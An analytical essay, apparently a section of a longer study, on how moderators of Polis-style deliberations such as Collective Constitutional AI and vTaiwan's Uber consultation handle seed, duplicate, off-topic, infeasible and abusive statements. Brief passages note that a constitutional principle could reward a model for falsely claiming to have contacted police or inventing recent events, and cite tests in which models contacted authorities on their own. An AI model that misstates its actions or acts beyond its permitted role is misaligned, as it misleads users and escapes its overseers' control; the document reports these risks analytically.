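One of the paper's examples of how public input changed the model also came from a seed statement. The researchers asked both models whether they agreed with avoiding information that isn't known with high confidence. The model trained on the public constitution agreed, while the other replied that it did not have principles in that sense. Anthropic's constitution has no such principle, so the comparison shows a difference between the two constitutions, but the researchers, rather than the public, wrote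 the underlying statement.

### The reply that seeds needed votes

A defender of the process can answer that seeds entered the constitution only with broad agreement from both opinion groups. Twelve of the 21 seeds, including two from Anthropic, have no direct match among the final principles. One of those two was about respect for non-Western perspectives, which several principles in the company's own constitution cover. The seeds' success rate of 43% also looks unremarkable, because fewer than half of the 275 statements can have qualified.

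Results from other conversations support this reply. Gelauff found that 70.1% of opening seeds won majority agreement, compared with 84.2% of the participants' statements that moderators approved. Disagreements made up 29.4% of the votes on seeds and 17.0% of those on participants' statements. Voters don't accept seeds just because organisers wrote them. The gap may partly arise because organisers often include contentious positions to find out where people divide. Moderators have also removed many of the participants' weaker statements, and routing favours statements that people agree with.

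Voting protects well against organisers who push something the public dislikes, but much less against organisers who choose among things the public would accept. Most statements in Collective Constitutional AI had fairly broad support, so an uncontroversial seed had a good chance of qualifying for the constitution. Someone who agrees that AI should not be aggressive might never have thought of proposing it, and might have cared more about something nobody wrote down. Polis does not ask participants to rank statements, so the votes don't show which issues mattered most to them.

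### Evidence from experiments and other wiki surveys

No controlled experiment seems to have given comparable groups different seed statements in Polis. The randomised trial in Gelauff's review of earlier work tested summaries of the results rather than seed statements.

Older survey research shows that the answers researchers offer can strongly affect the answers they get. *Wiki Surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2015) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people what they value in a job. Virtually everyone who was given five possible answers chose one of them, but nearly 60% of those who had to answer in their own words gave an answer outside the five. The effect is presumably weaker in Polis because participants can add statements, though most never do.

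Salganik and Levy also built All Our Ideas, a website where people choose between two ideas at a time and can add their own. Projects like this and Polis are called wiki surveys because respondents help write the questions. The New York City mayor's office used the site in 2010 to collect ideas for a greener city, starting with 25 seed ideas. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and contributed 464 ideas.

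An earlier version of the paper, *Wiki surveys* (2012), compares the scores of seeds and contributed ideas in New York and in an education survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In both, respondents contributed some of the highest-scoring ideas and some of the lowest. Some of their high-scoring ideas contained information that was new to the organisers. Others were familiar ideas in words the organisers would not have used, such as "Teach to think, not to regurgitate".

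Like Tang's result, this is good evidence that participants can improve on the seeds they are given. But nobody ran the same surveys with other seeds, so it does not show whether different seeds would have led people to different ideas.

Order effects are also largely untested. Gelauff suggests using the bug that equalised statements' odds of being shown in 2025 and 2026 as a natural experiment. If the gap in agreement between seeds and participants' statements narrowed during that period, routing would partly explain the gap.

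An organiser could test the effect of seeding more directly by randomly assigning participants to two conversations with the same prompt but different seeds. For Collective Constitutional AI, researchers could run a partial test on the published votes by removing the 21 seeds, recalculating the groups and scores, and selecting statements again until they contain 95 ideas. The new list would show what the seeds contributed directly, but the people who wrote its statements had probably read some of the seeds.

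## Rejecting spam and duplicates

Organisers can choose seed statements before the public joins, but most of a moderator's work comes afterwards. In the interview on archive.tw, Audrey Tang called moderating "mostly de-duplication". Spam and duplicates are the least controversial grounds for rejecting a statement, because voters have nothing to judge in spam and would have to judge the same thing twice if duplicates were accepted.

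### What counts as spam

Polis guidance uses "spam" mostly for nonsense, such as the Computational Democracy Project's examples "dfs34f43sdf" and "lol whatever". Neither makes a claim, so a vote to agree has no clear meaning. An irrelevant statement makes a claim that has no bearing on the question. For instance, another passenger could truthfully agree with the Project's example about looking at the sky from a bus, but it would still be irrelevant. Moderators can recognise nonsense without taking any view of the subject, but they have to decide what the subject covers before they can call a statement irrelevant.

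Some statements are hard to classify. One submission to a pilot of Collective Constitutional AI began "The first time you have a chance at the top is the second one" and went on in the same way. Huang and colleagues call it off-topic, but it has no identifiable topic, so it is closer to nonsense. "AI should be an ordained minister" looks like a joke but makes a clear claim about AI. The moderators let it through, and too few participants agreed with it for it to reach the constitution. Letting it through seems right, since voters can reject silly statements themselves.

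A nonsense statement is also poor evidence about its author. The Uber record, which *Sorting a Public* reprints in English translation, includes the rejected statement "I would like to tell you a secret". The same participant had written about using Uber abroad a minute earlier and later submitted three more statements. The moderator accepted those four. Another participant, whose statement "N/A" was rejected, had just made a point about carpooling that the moderator reworded and kept. Both participants may have been trying out the form.

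### Votes as a scarce resource

The main argument for rejecting spam and duplicates, and the one behind The Computational Democracy Project's rubric, is that it saves voters' time. Gelauff's figures for session lengths and votes imply that a vote takes seven or eight seconds, so if a thousand people each vote "pass" on a gibberish statement, they spend about two hours on it in total.

That is a worst case today, because Polis's routing soon stops showing a statement that people vote "pass" on. Routing is much less effective against duplicates. The published formula has no factor for similarity, so a second copy of a popular statement, which is also popular, keeps appearing. Moderators are therefore more useful against duplicates than against spam, at least in a large conversation where routing works.

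In Collective Constitutional AI, participants cast 38,252 votes, and the moderators kept 275 of 1,127 statements. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* estimated from *n* votes is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest when opinion is evenly split. The table compares the pool of statements the moderators kept with the full pool submitted.

| | 275 statements | 1,127 statements |
|---|---|---|
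| Votes per statement | 139 | 34 |
| Share of the pool an average participant votes on | 14% | 3% |
| Margin at even opinion | ±8 points | ±17 points |
| Margin within one of two equal opinion groups | ±12 points | ±24 points |

With 34 votes, a statement that half the public supports could easily appear to have 35% or 65% support. Agreement within each group matters more than overall support, because the researchers chose principles by their group-aware consensus. A statement needed about 85% agreement in each group to reach the 0.723 threshold. In the larger pool, chance would have decided many more of the close cases.

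These numbers are approximate. Early and popular statements got more votes than others, and some votes may have gone to statements that moderators later rejected. The formula treats the people who voted on a statement as a random sample of participants. The table is also based on the assumption that people would have voted just as often with four times as many statements in the pool.

The benefit also comes only from rejecting many statements. Adding one duplicate to a pool of 275 takes about half a vote from each of the others. Even cutting the pool to a quarter of its size only halves the margin of error, because precision grows with the square root of the number of votes.

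In one respect, the argument for rejecting duplicates is weaker than the argument for rejecting spam. Unlike a vote on gibberish, a vote on a second version of "AI should be honest" is still evidence of what people think about honesty. An analyst could pool the votes on both versions, counting each person only once. But Polis scores each statement separately, so duplicates produce several weak estimates instead of one strong one.

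### Thirty votes before writing

Organisers can also discourage people from writing duplicates. Collective Constitutional AI did this by requiring participants to cast 30 votes before writing a statement. The rule needed an exception for times when fewer than 30 statements were available, because the deliberation started with only 21 seed statements and nobody could have reached 30 votes.

Huang and colleagues report that requiring participants to vote on 30 statements before writing their own reduced duplicates and nonsense. This is plausible, although they give no figures from a version without the rule. Participants who find their idea among the 30 statements may vote on it instead of writing it again, and those who only want to type gibberish may not bother to vote 30 times first.

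The rule should work best at the beginning, when participants see every statement in the pool. Once the pool reaches 275 statements, a participant who votes on 30 before writing would have about an 11% chance of seeing a given statement, if all were equally likely to appear. If the pool already held five versions of the participant's idea, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 44%. Routing improves these odds for popular statements. The rule therefore does little to prevent the first few duplicates in a large pool. Moderators still rejected 852 statements with the rule in force, though the published totals do not show how many were duplicates.

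The rule also kept people from writing statements if they left before casting enough votes. Participants cast about 38 votes on average, so meeting the requirement took up most of a typical visit.

### What counts as a duplicate

The Computational Democracy Project advises moderators to reject "Traffic management has been really bad" as a duplicate if "We need better traffic management" is already in the conversation. Yet these two statements arguably fall under its own exception for subtle differences in meaning, because judging the past is different from asking for a change. Someone might think that traffic management has been bad but that a new mayor has already fixed it, or that it has been fine but could still be better.

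Tang's rule in the archive.tw interview was to reject a statement that addressed exactly the same thing as an earlier one, or correlated very highly with it, and to accept one that was similar but not equivalent. This suggests testing whether a reasonable person could vote differently on the two statements. Applied strictly, that test would keep both statements in the traffic pair. A moderator with a thousand statements to review might still reject one of the pair, because few people would vote differently on them and the conversation would lose little.

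"The AI should be honest" and "Ai should not lie", both from Collective Constitutional AI, are even closer in meaning. But a chatbot can leave out an inconvenient fact without lying, and many people would not call that honest. A user who likes the chatbot to play characters in stories might want it to be honest but hesitate to ban lying outright. The moderators accepted both statements, and both scored highly enough to be selected for the constitution.

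The votes can't settle much about whether participants saw a difference between the two statements. If votes had been spread evenly and at random, only about 19 people would have voted on both. Most people will also vote the same way on two popular statements, even unrelated ones. If 95% of people agree with each, about 90% will vote the same way on both. A researcher would need to find people who disagreed with one or both, and there might be one or two among 19 voters. Comparing votes works better in a divided conversation, like the one on Uber, than in one where people agree on most things.

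### Identical statements about Uber

On 20 July 2015, two participants in the Uber conversation submitted "Uber offers a winwin service for both passengers and drivers" within three minutes of each other. The moderator rejected the earlier copy and accepted the later one, so voters could still vote on the sentence.

A week later, according to the record in *Sorting a Public*, participant 1234 submitted "I think Uber provides a convenient and high quality service" three times in just over three minutes. Participant 1270 submitted the same sentence less than two minutes later. The moderator rejected all four statements (114 to 117).

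The copies may have been accidental or part of a small campaign, and the record doesn't show which. They came one or two minutes apart, too far apart for a double click, but under Tang's strict moderation participant 1234 may have seen no sign that the statement had arrived and submitted it again. Participant 1270 could be the same person on another device, because Polis can count one person twice. The timing is also consistent with a campaign in which two people pasted a sentence that somebody had sent them.

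Voters need only one copy of a statement, whatever the reason for the duplicates. The reason matters to anyone who wants to treat the number of submissions as a sign of support, since one impatient person might have submitted four copies.

Duplication also justifies rejecting only three of the four. The moderator may have thought the fourth duplicated an accepted statement that Uber is better quality than a taxi, but the accepted statement doesn't mention convenience. The moderator may also have rejected the fourth because it makes two claims, which would be a separate ground for rejection.

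### Merging after the vote

After moderation in Collective Constitutional AI, three people merged overlapping statements among those selected for the constitution. Huang and colleagues describe two passes, one to remove remaining duplicates and another to combine similar ideas.

One reason for rejecting duplicates was to reduce the risk that training would go wrong, which was also a reason for the target of 95 ideas. Another was to avoid giving an idea extra weight merely because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions.

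The paper's appendix groups the similar statements by theme. The largest group has thirteen statements on honesty, accuracy and reliability, which the team reduced to eight:

- It combined three statements about giving facts and accurate answers.
- It combined "The AI should be honest" with statements about being reliable and telling the truth.
- It combined two about helping users with information truthfully.
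- It left five as they were: not lying, not providing misinformation, admitting flaws, giving information only when very confident of it, and admitting to not having definite answers.

The team thus kept "honest" and "not lie" separate even at this stage. Voters could reasonably have told the two statements apart, but the distinction almost disappeared when the team turned them into instructions, and a model probably can't distinguish the resulting principles. In Anthropic's published constitution, principle 2 is to choose the response that is "as reliable, honest, and close to the truth as possible". Principle 16, which appears to be the one about lying, is to choose the response that is "as truthful as possible".

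The appendix can also be used to estimate how merging changed the balance of themes in the list. It shows about 72 statements merged into 34 principles, counting three statements for a row whose originals are misprinted. If each of the other 41 principles came from a single statement, the team started with about 113 statements. The table gives each theme's share of the list before and after merging.

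| Theme | Statements before | Principles after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, accuracy and reliability | 13 | 8 | 12% | 11% |
| Objectivity and lack of bias | 10 | 4 | 9% | 5% |
| Benefiting humans | 6 | 2 | 5% | 3% |
| Racism and sexism | 3 | 1 | 3% | 1% |
| Accessibility for people with disabilities | 3 | 1 | 3% | 1% |
| Statements with no listed duplicate | 41 | 41 | 36% | 55% |

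Honesty kept almost all of its share of the list, while racism and disability lost about half of theirs. Statements that resembled no others on the list gained the most. The training method judges pairs of answers against a principle. If it uses all principles equally often, each principle's share of the list is also its share of the training. A principle that favours responses with "the least jealousy towards humans" then counts as much as the only principle on disability, which combines three statements.

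One of these isolated principles, which favours the "least scary" response, seems to have had a visible effect. When Huang and colleagues asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's own list told one. This is a single exchange, but it suggests that an idea can influence the model even if it appears on the list only once.

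Merging has some advantages over rejection. It happens after people have voted, so it preserves the evidence, and the appendix shows which statements went into each principle. Three people made the decisions, and anyone who disagrees can redo them. The weakness of merging is that nobody voted on the combined text. Participants who approved "AI should not encourage racism" may not have seen the statement on sexual preference that was merged with it, though each statement won broad support separately.

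An organiser who plans to merge statements later can accept near-duplicates during the conversation, but other statements will then receive fewer votes.

### What the number of duplicates can tell

Keeping duplicates gives an idea extra weight that depends partly on chance. Two participants may write the same thing only because Polis never showed either of them the other's version. A determined group can also submit an idea many times. Tang expected this on heated subjects, where some people keep repeating the same opinions, and valued Polis for sparing everyone else the repetition.

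But when people independently submit the same idea, the repetition is one of the few clues in Polis to what matters most to participants. Votes show whether participants agree with a statement, not how much it matters to them. Most may agree that AI should be creative if somebody asks them, but if fifty people propose, without prompting, that it should be honest, honesty is probably on many people's minds.

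Huang and colleagues concede that keeping the duplicates would, in a sense, have "better preserved majority opinions". They debated whether to keep them and were not sure they had chosen correctly. They were discussing duplicates among the 275 accepted statements, but the point applies equally to duplicates that moderators had already rejected. Anthropic's own constitution had no restriction on repetition and uses the word "harmless" six times. It could therefore emphasise an idea by repeating it, which the public's list mostly could not do.

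In the Uber record, six participants submitted statements that mentioned insurance, and the moderator accepted only one of these statements. Some of the others were long or made several points, so duplication was not the only likely reason for rejecting them. The moderator also entered at least four of their own statements calling for insurance. Someone who saw only the accepted statements would think that insurance was largely the organisers' concern.

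The raw count would mislead in the other direction, though. The organisers' statements on insurance were already in circulation when those six people wrote. *Sorting a Public* finds that similar statements tended to arrive in waves and that some seem to answer earlier ones, so they are not independent. The 30-vote rule also distorts the count, because it leads some people who share an idea to vote for the existing version instead of submitting their own.

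Organisers can avoid most of this dilemma by showing voters one version and publishing how many submissions it represents. They would still need to remove repeat submissions by the same author, as with participant 1234. The export contains the data for this, but somebody has to match the duplicates by hand or with software.

### Independence of clones

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, a voting rule satisfies independence of clones if adding a near-copy of an existing option does not change the outcome. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) traces the idea to a 1987 paper by Nicolaus Tideman.

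*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains it with a group choosing between two restaurants, where 55 people prefer the Indian one and 45 the Chinese one. Somebody then lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant as separate options, and everyone slightly prefers the ground floor to the other. The Borda count, a traditional voting rule, gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. The ground floor gets two points from each of the 45 and one from each of the 55, for a total of 145. The Indian restaurant gets two points from each of the 55, for a total of 110. The Chinese restaurant therefore wins, even though 55 of the 100 people still prefer the Indian one.

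This matters for AI because reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, behaves like the Borda count. People choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score new answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that under idealised conditions the standard method ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the scores can depend on how many versions of each answer are in the sample.

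Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method is not robust to near-copies and propose weighting each answer by how different it is from the others. An answer and its near-copy then roughly share the weight the answer had alone. To test this, they had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-copies to the data, the highest-scoring topic under the standard method changed from romance to art, while the weighted method's scores barely changed. The judges were simulated and there was only one prompt, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

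*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that people can easily copy a model's answers, or even a whole model, and make small changes. It suggests aiming for composition consistency, which is stricter than independence of clones because it also governs which of the near-copies should win.

A constitution raises the same issue because, as Halpern and colleagues note, it combines people's preferences about principles. Polis avoids the simplest form of the restaurant problem. People vote on each statement separately instead of ranking it against others, so a copy takes no points from other statements. Copies still divide participants' attention and can shift the opinion groups. If every accepted statement becomes a principle, copies also take up more of the training.

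The target of 95 distinct ideas partly solved this problem, because duplicates did not take up places on the list. Merging similar statements then reduced the extra weight that repeated ideas had in training but did not remove it, since there were still eight principles on honesty. Huang and colleagues also mention that they could have kept all the statements and used consensus scores to set how often each was used in training. Another option would be to give statements less weight the more they resemble others. All thirteen statements on honesty could then have stayed on the list, each with a smaller weight, without anyone having to decide which were duplicates.

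Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, develop such weights for social media feeds, where campaigns use AI to produce many variations of one message. They argue that no threshold can reliably separate duplicates from independent posts, because similarity is a matter of degree. Their method limits the total visibility of a group of near-copies, however many there are, and also requires that every post have some chance of appearing. If a campaign added 100 variations of a statement to a pool of 275 and Polis showed all statements equally often, the campaign would get 27% of the views. Under a rule like theirs, it would get little more than the share of views that the original statement and those most like it had before.

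A version of Polis that worked this way could show near-duplicates less often instead of relying on a moderator to reject them. Someone would still have to choose the measure of similarity, which would determine whether "honest" and "not lie" count as similar. Berriaud and colleagues don't specify a measure, but say that it should be transparent and agreed upon. A campaign could also avoid having its statements shown less often by writing ones that really are different.

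Independence of clones is a good reason to stop copies of a statement from changing the scores or the training, but organisers can still report how many people submitted the idea. In the theory, the number of copies is an accident of who nominated what, and preferences show up in the votes. In Polis, however, writing a statement is also a sign that the author cares about the idea.

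## Rejecting statements as off-topic or technically infeasible

A moderator who rejects a statement as irrelevant may remove its idea from the conversation entirely, whereas rejecting a duplicate leaves another version in place. Organisers also call statements "irrelevant" for several different faults, and a moderator needs different knowledge to recognise each one.

| Why a statement may seem irrelevant | Example | What the moderator has to judge |
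|---|---|---|
| It is about another subject | A bus passenger's remark about the sky | What the prompt covers |
| It asks for something the system cannot do | "The AI should report illegal activity" | What the system can do, and how much of it the organisers could change |
| It describes a product feature rather than a value | A demand that AI use the latest database | Where features end and values begin |
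| It challenges the question or the consultation | A claim that citizens need not give their opinions on Uber | Whether the organisers' own choices are open to debate |

Whether a statement is off-topic depends mostly on the prompt. Devine and colleagues asked an international group to name its priorities for governing AI and deliberately left the question open. Participants wrote about poaching, water use in farming and the UN's development goals, and the organisers analysed these statements along with the rest. Under Anthropic's prompt, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", a moderator could reasonably have rejected statements on all three subjects.

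A narrow prompt can also make a useful statement look irrelevant. vTaiwan asked whether UberX needed to obey the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. One participant answered that Uber was a matchmaking platform and belonged to the IT industry, which shifted the debate to what kind of business Uber is. The moderator accepted the statement, and it received many positive votes. According to *Sorting a Public*, statements like this may matter less as opinions than as attempts to redefine the issue.

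Some statements both introduce another subject and challenge the question. A participant in the Uber conversation wrote that the debate focused too much on Uber and should turn to self-driving cars, then asked three questions about them. The moderator rejected this statement and, six minutes later, entered a short one about the need to consider self-driving cars and unemployment among taxi drivers, which left out the complaint about the debate's focus. The moderator may have rejected the original for its form rather than its scope, since it was long and made several points, and vTaiwan had asked for one opinion per statement.

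### The published rejections from Collective Constitutional AI

Moderators rejected 852 statements in Collective Constitutional AI. The organisers' two accounts of the project quote four that the organisers considered out of scope. The paper's examples are "The AI should report illegal activity" and "The AI should be up to date with all current events". Huang and colleagues explain that the model cannot report crimes and that training it on the latest news would take more than a change to its constitution.

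The project announcement gives two more examples of subjective judgement. One was a statement that AI should take its information "from the latest and most updated database", and the other was that AI should be "restricted from those with a criminal record" and set up in a way that limits illegal uses. Huang and colleagues concede there that reasonable people can disagree with these decisions.

The two statements about up-to-date information probably both express a wish to avoid outdated answers. A moderator could have reworded them as a rule that AI should warn users when its information may be out of date, which even a model with no access to the news can follow. The team reworded statements where it could, but this change would have replaced the participant's proposal with a more modest one.

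The statement about illegal activity does not specify who should receive the report. Huang and colleagues evidently had the authorities in mind, and a chatbot that only writes answers cannot contact them. The chatbot can still tell a user that something they describe is illegal, or suggest that they report it. Most readers would probably take "report" to mean more than that, so the moderators' interpretation was reasonable, but it made the statement infeasible.

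The statement about criminal records contains two proposals. The first, limiting illegal uses, concerns the model's behaviour. The public constitution has a principle against helping with unlawful acts, so moderators could have split the statement and treated this half as a duplicate. The second proposal concerns who may use the product. A principle for choosing between two answers cannot keep a person from opening an account, but a company could ask for a background check, so the obstacle is policy rather than technology. The announcement does not say which ground the moderators applied, and they may also have found the proposal discriminatory.

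### The argument from feasibility

The organisers' case for rejecting infeasible statements has three steps:

1. The exercise has to produce principles that Anthropic can use in training.
2. Anthropic cannot use these statements in training.
3. Participants would therefore waste their effort by voting on them.

The paper more or less states the first two steps. It does not state the third, but the Polis guidance the team drew on emphasizes saving voters' time.

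The constitution needed usable principles, but the votes could have served other purposes too. Huang and colleagues define alignment with public input as behaviour that is "consistent with a public's preferences for its behavior". If most people want AI to report crimes and the model does not report them, it falls short of this standard, whatever the reason. Because moderators removed the statement about reporting crimes, nobody knows whether the model falls short in this way.

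The researchers had another chance to remove statements they couldn't use after the vote, when they "filtered for statements that we could turn into CAI-ready principles". They could have dropped the statement on crime then and published its level of support. They published examples of statements that had failed for lack of agreement, and could easily have listed popular but unusable ones too.

A defender could reply that the project had a limited remit. Huang and colleagues say that it does not address public input into organisational or governance decisions, and they worry about presenting their method as suitable for those. A company's choice to pass information to the police or to accept a customer is arguably such a decision. This is a better reason for rejection than infeasibility because it doesn't depend on what the model can do. But participants would need to know about this limit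 before they write their statements. The instructions asked for principles for the chatbot's behaviour, and "The AI should report illegal activity" looks like one.

The case for keeping such statements out of the training itself is much stronger. The training method compares only written answers, so a principle that favours reporting illegal activity could reward the model for falsely claiming to have called the police. A principle about being up to date could reward it for confidently making up recent events.

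Something similar may have happened with an accepted principle, which favours answers that indicate learning from mistakes. When the researchers asked each model whether it could learn new things, the one trained on the public constitution replied "Absolutely!" and said that it became smarter with more data. The one trained on Anthropic's list said that its knowledge did not change after its initial training. Anthropic's list also discourages answers implying that the model can act in the world beyond writing a response, and the public constitution has no equivalent. This is only one exchange, but it is consistent with how the training works.

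Some accepted principles may also have had little effect on the model. A principle affects training only if some of the training prompts lead to answers that differ in the relevant way. The team used the same prompts for both models. In the announcement, Huang and colleagues call this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

The remaining step, that votes on infeasible statements are wasted, depends on how many such statements there are, which the published totals do not show. If moderators had accepted 50 infeasible statements on top of the 275, the average number of votes per statement would have fallen from 139 to 118, and the margin of error on an evenly split statement would have risen from about 8.3 to 9.0 percentage points. For a single statement, 139 votes at seven or eight seconds each take about 17 minutes in total,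 spread across a thousand people.

Participants might have gained something from those 17 minutes. The public constitution favours answers that invade privacy least and answers that are as law-abiding as possible. These aims conflict when a statement proposes that the AI report users' crimes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address trade-offs between conflicting principles, and a vote on reporting crimes would have given them some evidence about one such trade-off.

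A more serious problem than lost time is that people may expect their votes to have an effect. An organiser who invites a thousand people to vote on a proposal, knowing that nothing will follow, risks misleading them. The organiser can avoid this by telling participants which kinds of proposal cannot affect the training and that the results will still include those proposals.

The organisers alone decide what counts as feasible. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) chose the criteria together, and CIP then moderated the statements alone. Participants were poorly placed to dispute its decisions, even if they learned of them. Even the researchers found the training harder than expected, and according to the announcement, they might not have managed it without close help from the method's developers. The paper suggests showing future participants examples of model behaviour.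 This might also help them see what a principle can and cannot change.

### How infeasibility dates

A statement that no chatbot could act on in 2023 may describe an ordinary feature a few years later. Models can now search the web while they answer, and developers connect them to tools that send email or run programs. Neither ability comes from a constitution, so Huang and colleagues were right that up-to-date information requires other mechanisms. But a principle can govern how a model uses those mechanisms, for example by favouring answers that check recent sources when a question depends on the news. A model still cannot literally know "all current events".

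The proposal to report illegal activity has changed more. A model with access to email can write to the police, and Anthropic's 2025 system card, which covers how the company tested its new models, describes tests in which models contacted the authorities. The questions now are whether a model should do this, on what evidence, and who is responsible if it accuses an innocent person. The exercise was designed to answer questions about values like these.

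Votes from 2023 would not settle these questions. Participants would have been judging a hypothetical ability. The statement also does not distinguish between a planned murder and an unpaid fine, so two people could agree with it and want very different systems. Still, the votes would have provided a baseline for comparison with later opinion, which later analysis cannot reconstruct.

The proposal about criminal records was as technically feasible in 2023 as it is now, because a company could already check its customers' records. The main objection is that excluding people for past offences is unfair, and voters could have judged that for themselves.

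Developers' rules also rest on assumptions about what a model can do. Under the rules Anthropic published in 2023, a model should prefer answers that do not imply it "can or will take actions in the world other than writing a response". This was sensible for a chatbot that could only write, but a model that can send email would misstate its abilities to users if it followed the rule strictly.

Devine and colleagues argue that public deliberation on AI should be repeated as the technology changes, with the results of each round informing the next. An organiser who does this could publish a list of the statements set aside as infeasible, with the reason and date for each, and put each one to a vote when its reason no longer applies. For a single exercise, it would be simpler to let people vote on infeasible statements and leave those statements out of the training.

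### An objection to the consultation itself

Statement 30 in the Uber record, written by the moderator, calls on the government to try to suspend Uber's business and adds that "Citizens do not have to express their opinions on this matter." A moderator could easily call a statement like this off-topic or disruptive, since it denies that the consultation is needed.

On the second day of voting, three participants submitted long statements within about twenty minutes, arguing that Uber was operating illegally and criticising the government for allowing it. The moderator rejected all three, possibly for their length, and then entered several shorter statements, including statement 30. According to *Sorting a Public*, statement 30 was probably a less wordy version of the participants' complaints.

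In the English translation, however, none of the three says that citizens need not be consulted. The closest is one participant's worry about citizens having to take action against an illegal business. If the translation is accurate, the moderator made the objection to the consultation more explicit than the participants had.

The group that favoured regulation viewed statement 30 positively at first, but by the end it had received more negative votes than any other statement. Audrey Tang, the moderator, briefed the face-to-face meeting that followed the online stage. Tang normally left out statements that hardly anyone supported, thinking they were probably just bad ideas, but made an exception for one that was almost certainly statement 30. In Tang's paraphrase, it said that there should be no conversation and the government should just fine Uber.

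Tang reasoned that the opposite of an unpopular statement can be worth knowing. Most participants had disagreed with stopping the discussion, and Tang thought it would help those at the meeting to hear that. Tang also admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary.

The votes are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Statement 30 makes two claims, and anyone who wanted Uber to stay had reason to disagree with the first, whatever they thought of the consultation. The group more favourable to Uber seemed to be larger by the end, so much of the disagreement may have been about suspending the company. The voters had also all chosen to take part, and people who considered the consultation pointless had less reason to join.

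Accepting the objection was still better than rejecting it, because it gave critics of the consultation a statement to agree with and let the organisers learn how many critics there were. The moderator also entered statement 37, which said that government institutions should give their views on Uber before the consultation started. Forty-two minutes earlier, a participant had submitted a long statement that asked about the government's stance, and the moderator rejected it. Statement 37 deals only with the process, so a vote on it is easier to interpret.

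Even when moderators accept an objection, readers of the results may not notice it. *Sorting a Public* describes a Danish consultation on the future of schools in which unionised teachers flooded a municipality's Facebook page with messages questioning the authority of the process. The researchers involved mapped the debate by the hashtags people used together. On the map, the protest looked like one theme among many, alongside topics such as indoor climate and schoolyards.

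Polis could hide a protest in a similar way. An objection that only one opinion group supports is left out of any list based on group-aware consensus. It may still appear among the statements that distinguish that group, but somebody has to recognise it as a challenge to the exercise and report it, as Tang did.

### Scope in Taiwan's AI deliberations

Whether a statement is feasible depends partly on who is running the deliberation. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) defined the subject of its 2023 deliberations broadly, describing the aim as a public consensus on the needs and risks of AI. One of the main concerns in moda's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* was whether workers or employers would benefit from the labour that technology frees up. This would have made a poor principle for Collective Constitutional AI, because a chatbot can't settle the question by choosing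 one answer over another, but a government can act on it through employment policy.

The scope of the ministry's next large exercise was set before the public took part. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) describes an online deliberation on 23 March 2024, in which 447 people met in 44 groups on a Stanford University platform instead of Polis. The organisers set four questions, mostly about how large platforms should use AI to protect the reliability of information, and prepared several policy proposals for each. Two short videos helped keep the discussions on the issues in the briefing materials.

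This approach removes much of the need to reject statements, but it makes the organisers' choices harder to examine. Participants had some room to raise their own points, since each group could put forward two questions for experts. But if an idea never came up because the briefing materials focused on other topics, there is no record of it, whereas a Polis export at least preserves the text of rejected statements.

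The clearest rule on scope comes from the 2023 project that vTaiwan helped run. Devine and colleagues excluded statements that were targeted, harmful, unrelated or "derailing", and logged every decision. A strict moderator could reject almost any criticism of the exercise as "derailing". These moderators accepted "We need less discussion on how to moralise AI", which 42 participants agreed with and 4 opposed. That statement is a milder challenge than statement 30 because it criticises a kind of discussion without saying that the public should stay out of it.

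They also accepted statements that did not answer the question. In one part of the project, an international youth group discussed whether AI should follow universal principles or adapt its answers to local cultures. A language model later sorted 54 of the statements by theme and classified 12 as being about regulating AI and taking no position on the question. It listed 93% agreement for these 12 (186 agreements and 13 disagreements), compared with 77% for universal principles and 71% for local adaptation.

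Those figures can't be complete vote totals. The model listed 104 disagreements in total for the 17 statements on local adaptation, but a single statement, that ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if the country does not respect human rights, received 195. If the figures were right, they would support a stricter rule, because vague, off-topic statements could fill the list of consensus. The sorting is more useful than the totals because it separated the statements that missed the question after people had voted on them, so the moderators did not have to reject them beforehand.

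## Abusive, unclear and multi-part statements, and how moderators rewrote them

Moderators also reject statements for their wording, even when they are new, feasible and on topic. A statement that is insulting or garbled, or that combines two proposals, may still contain an idea worth voting on. A moderator can often keep the idea by entering a new version, but people then vote on the moderator's wording instead of the participant's.

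### Abuse and unpopular views

The Crowd Wisdom Project has the most detailed rule on abuse. It expects people to be civil whatever their views, because there are limits to "what is appropriate for others to vote upon". For Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues list "hateful" statements in the project announcement and "hateful or offensive" ones in the later paper. The later wording is much broader, because people can be offended by an opinion that insults nobody.

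Voting is enough to deal with a silly proposal, but voters have to read a slur before they can vote against it, and the people it targets may leave. This is a good reason to remove abuse before anyone sees it, but it doesn't justify removing opinions that most participants will dislike.

The American exercise included the statement "AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Some participants probably found it objectionable, but it criticises a set of principles and insults no one. The moderators accepted it, and too few people agreed with it for it to reach the constitution. If the moderators had rejected it, nobody could have told whether the public opposed the idea or had never had the chance to consider it.

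A moderator can separate the two cases by asking whether the insult can be removed without changing the proposal. If someone had called supporters of DEI idiots and demanded that AI ignore them, the moderator could have dropped the insult and kept the demand. But if someone proposes that a chatbot refuse to help members of a certain religion, the proposal itself is discriminatory, and politer wording would not change that.

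Neither account by Huang and colleagues quotes a statement that moderators rejected as hateful. The rejected statements they do quote all raise questions of scope or feasibility, so readers can't tell what the moderators counted as abusive. The team's published data may contain examples, but a researcher would have to guess why moderators rejected each one.

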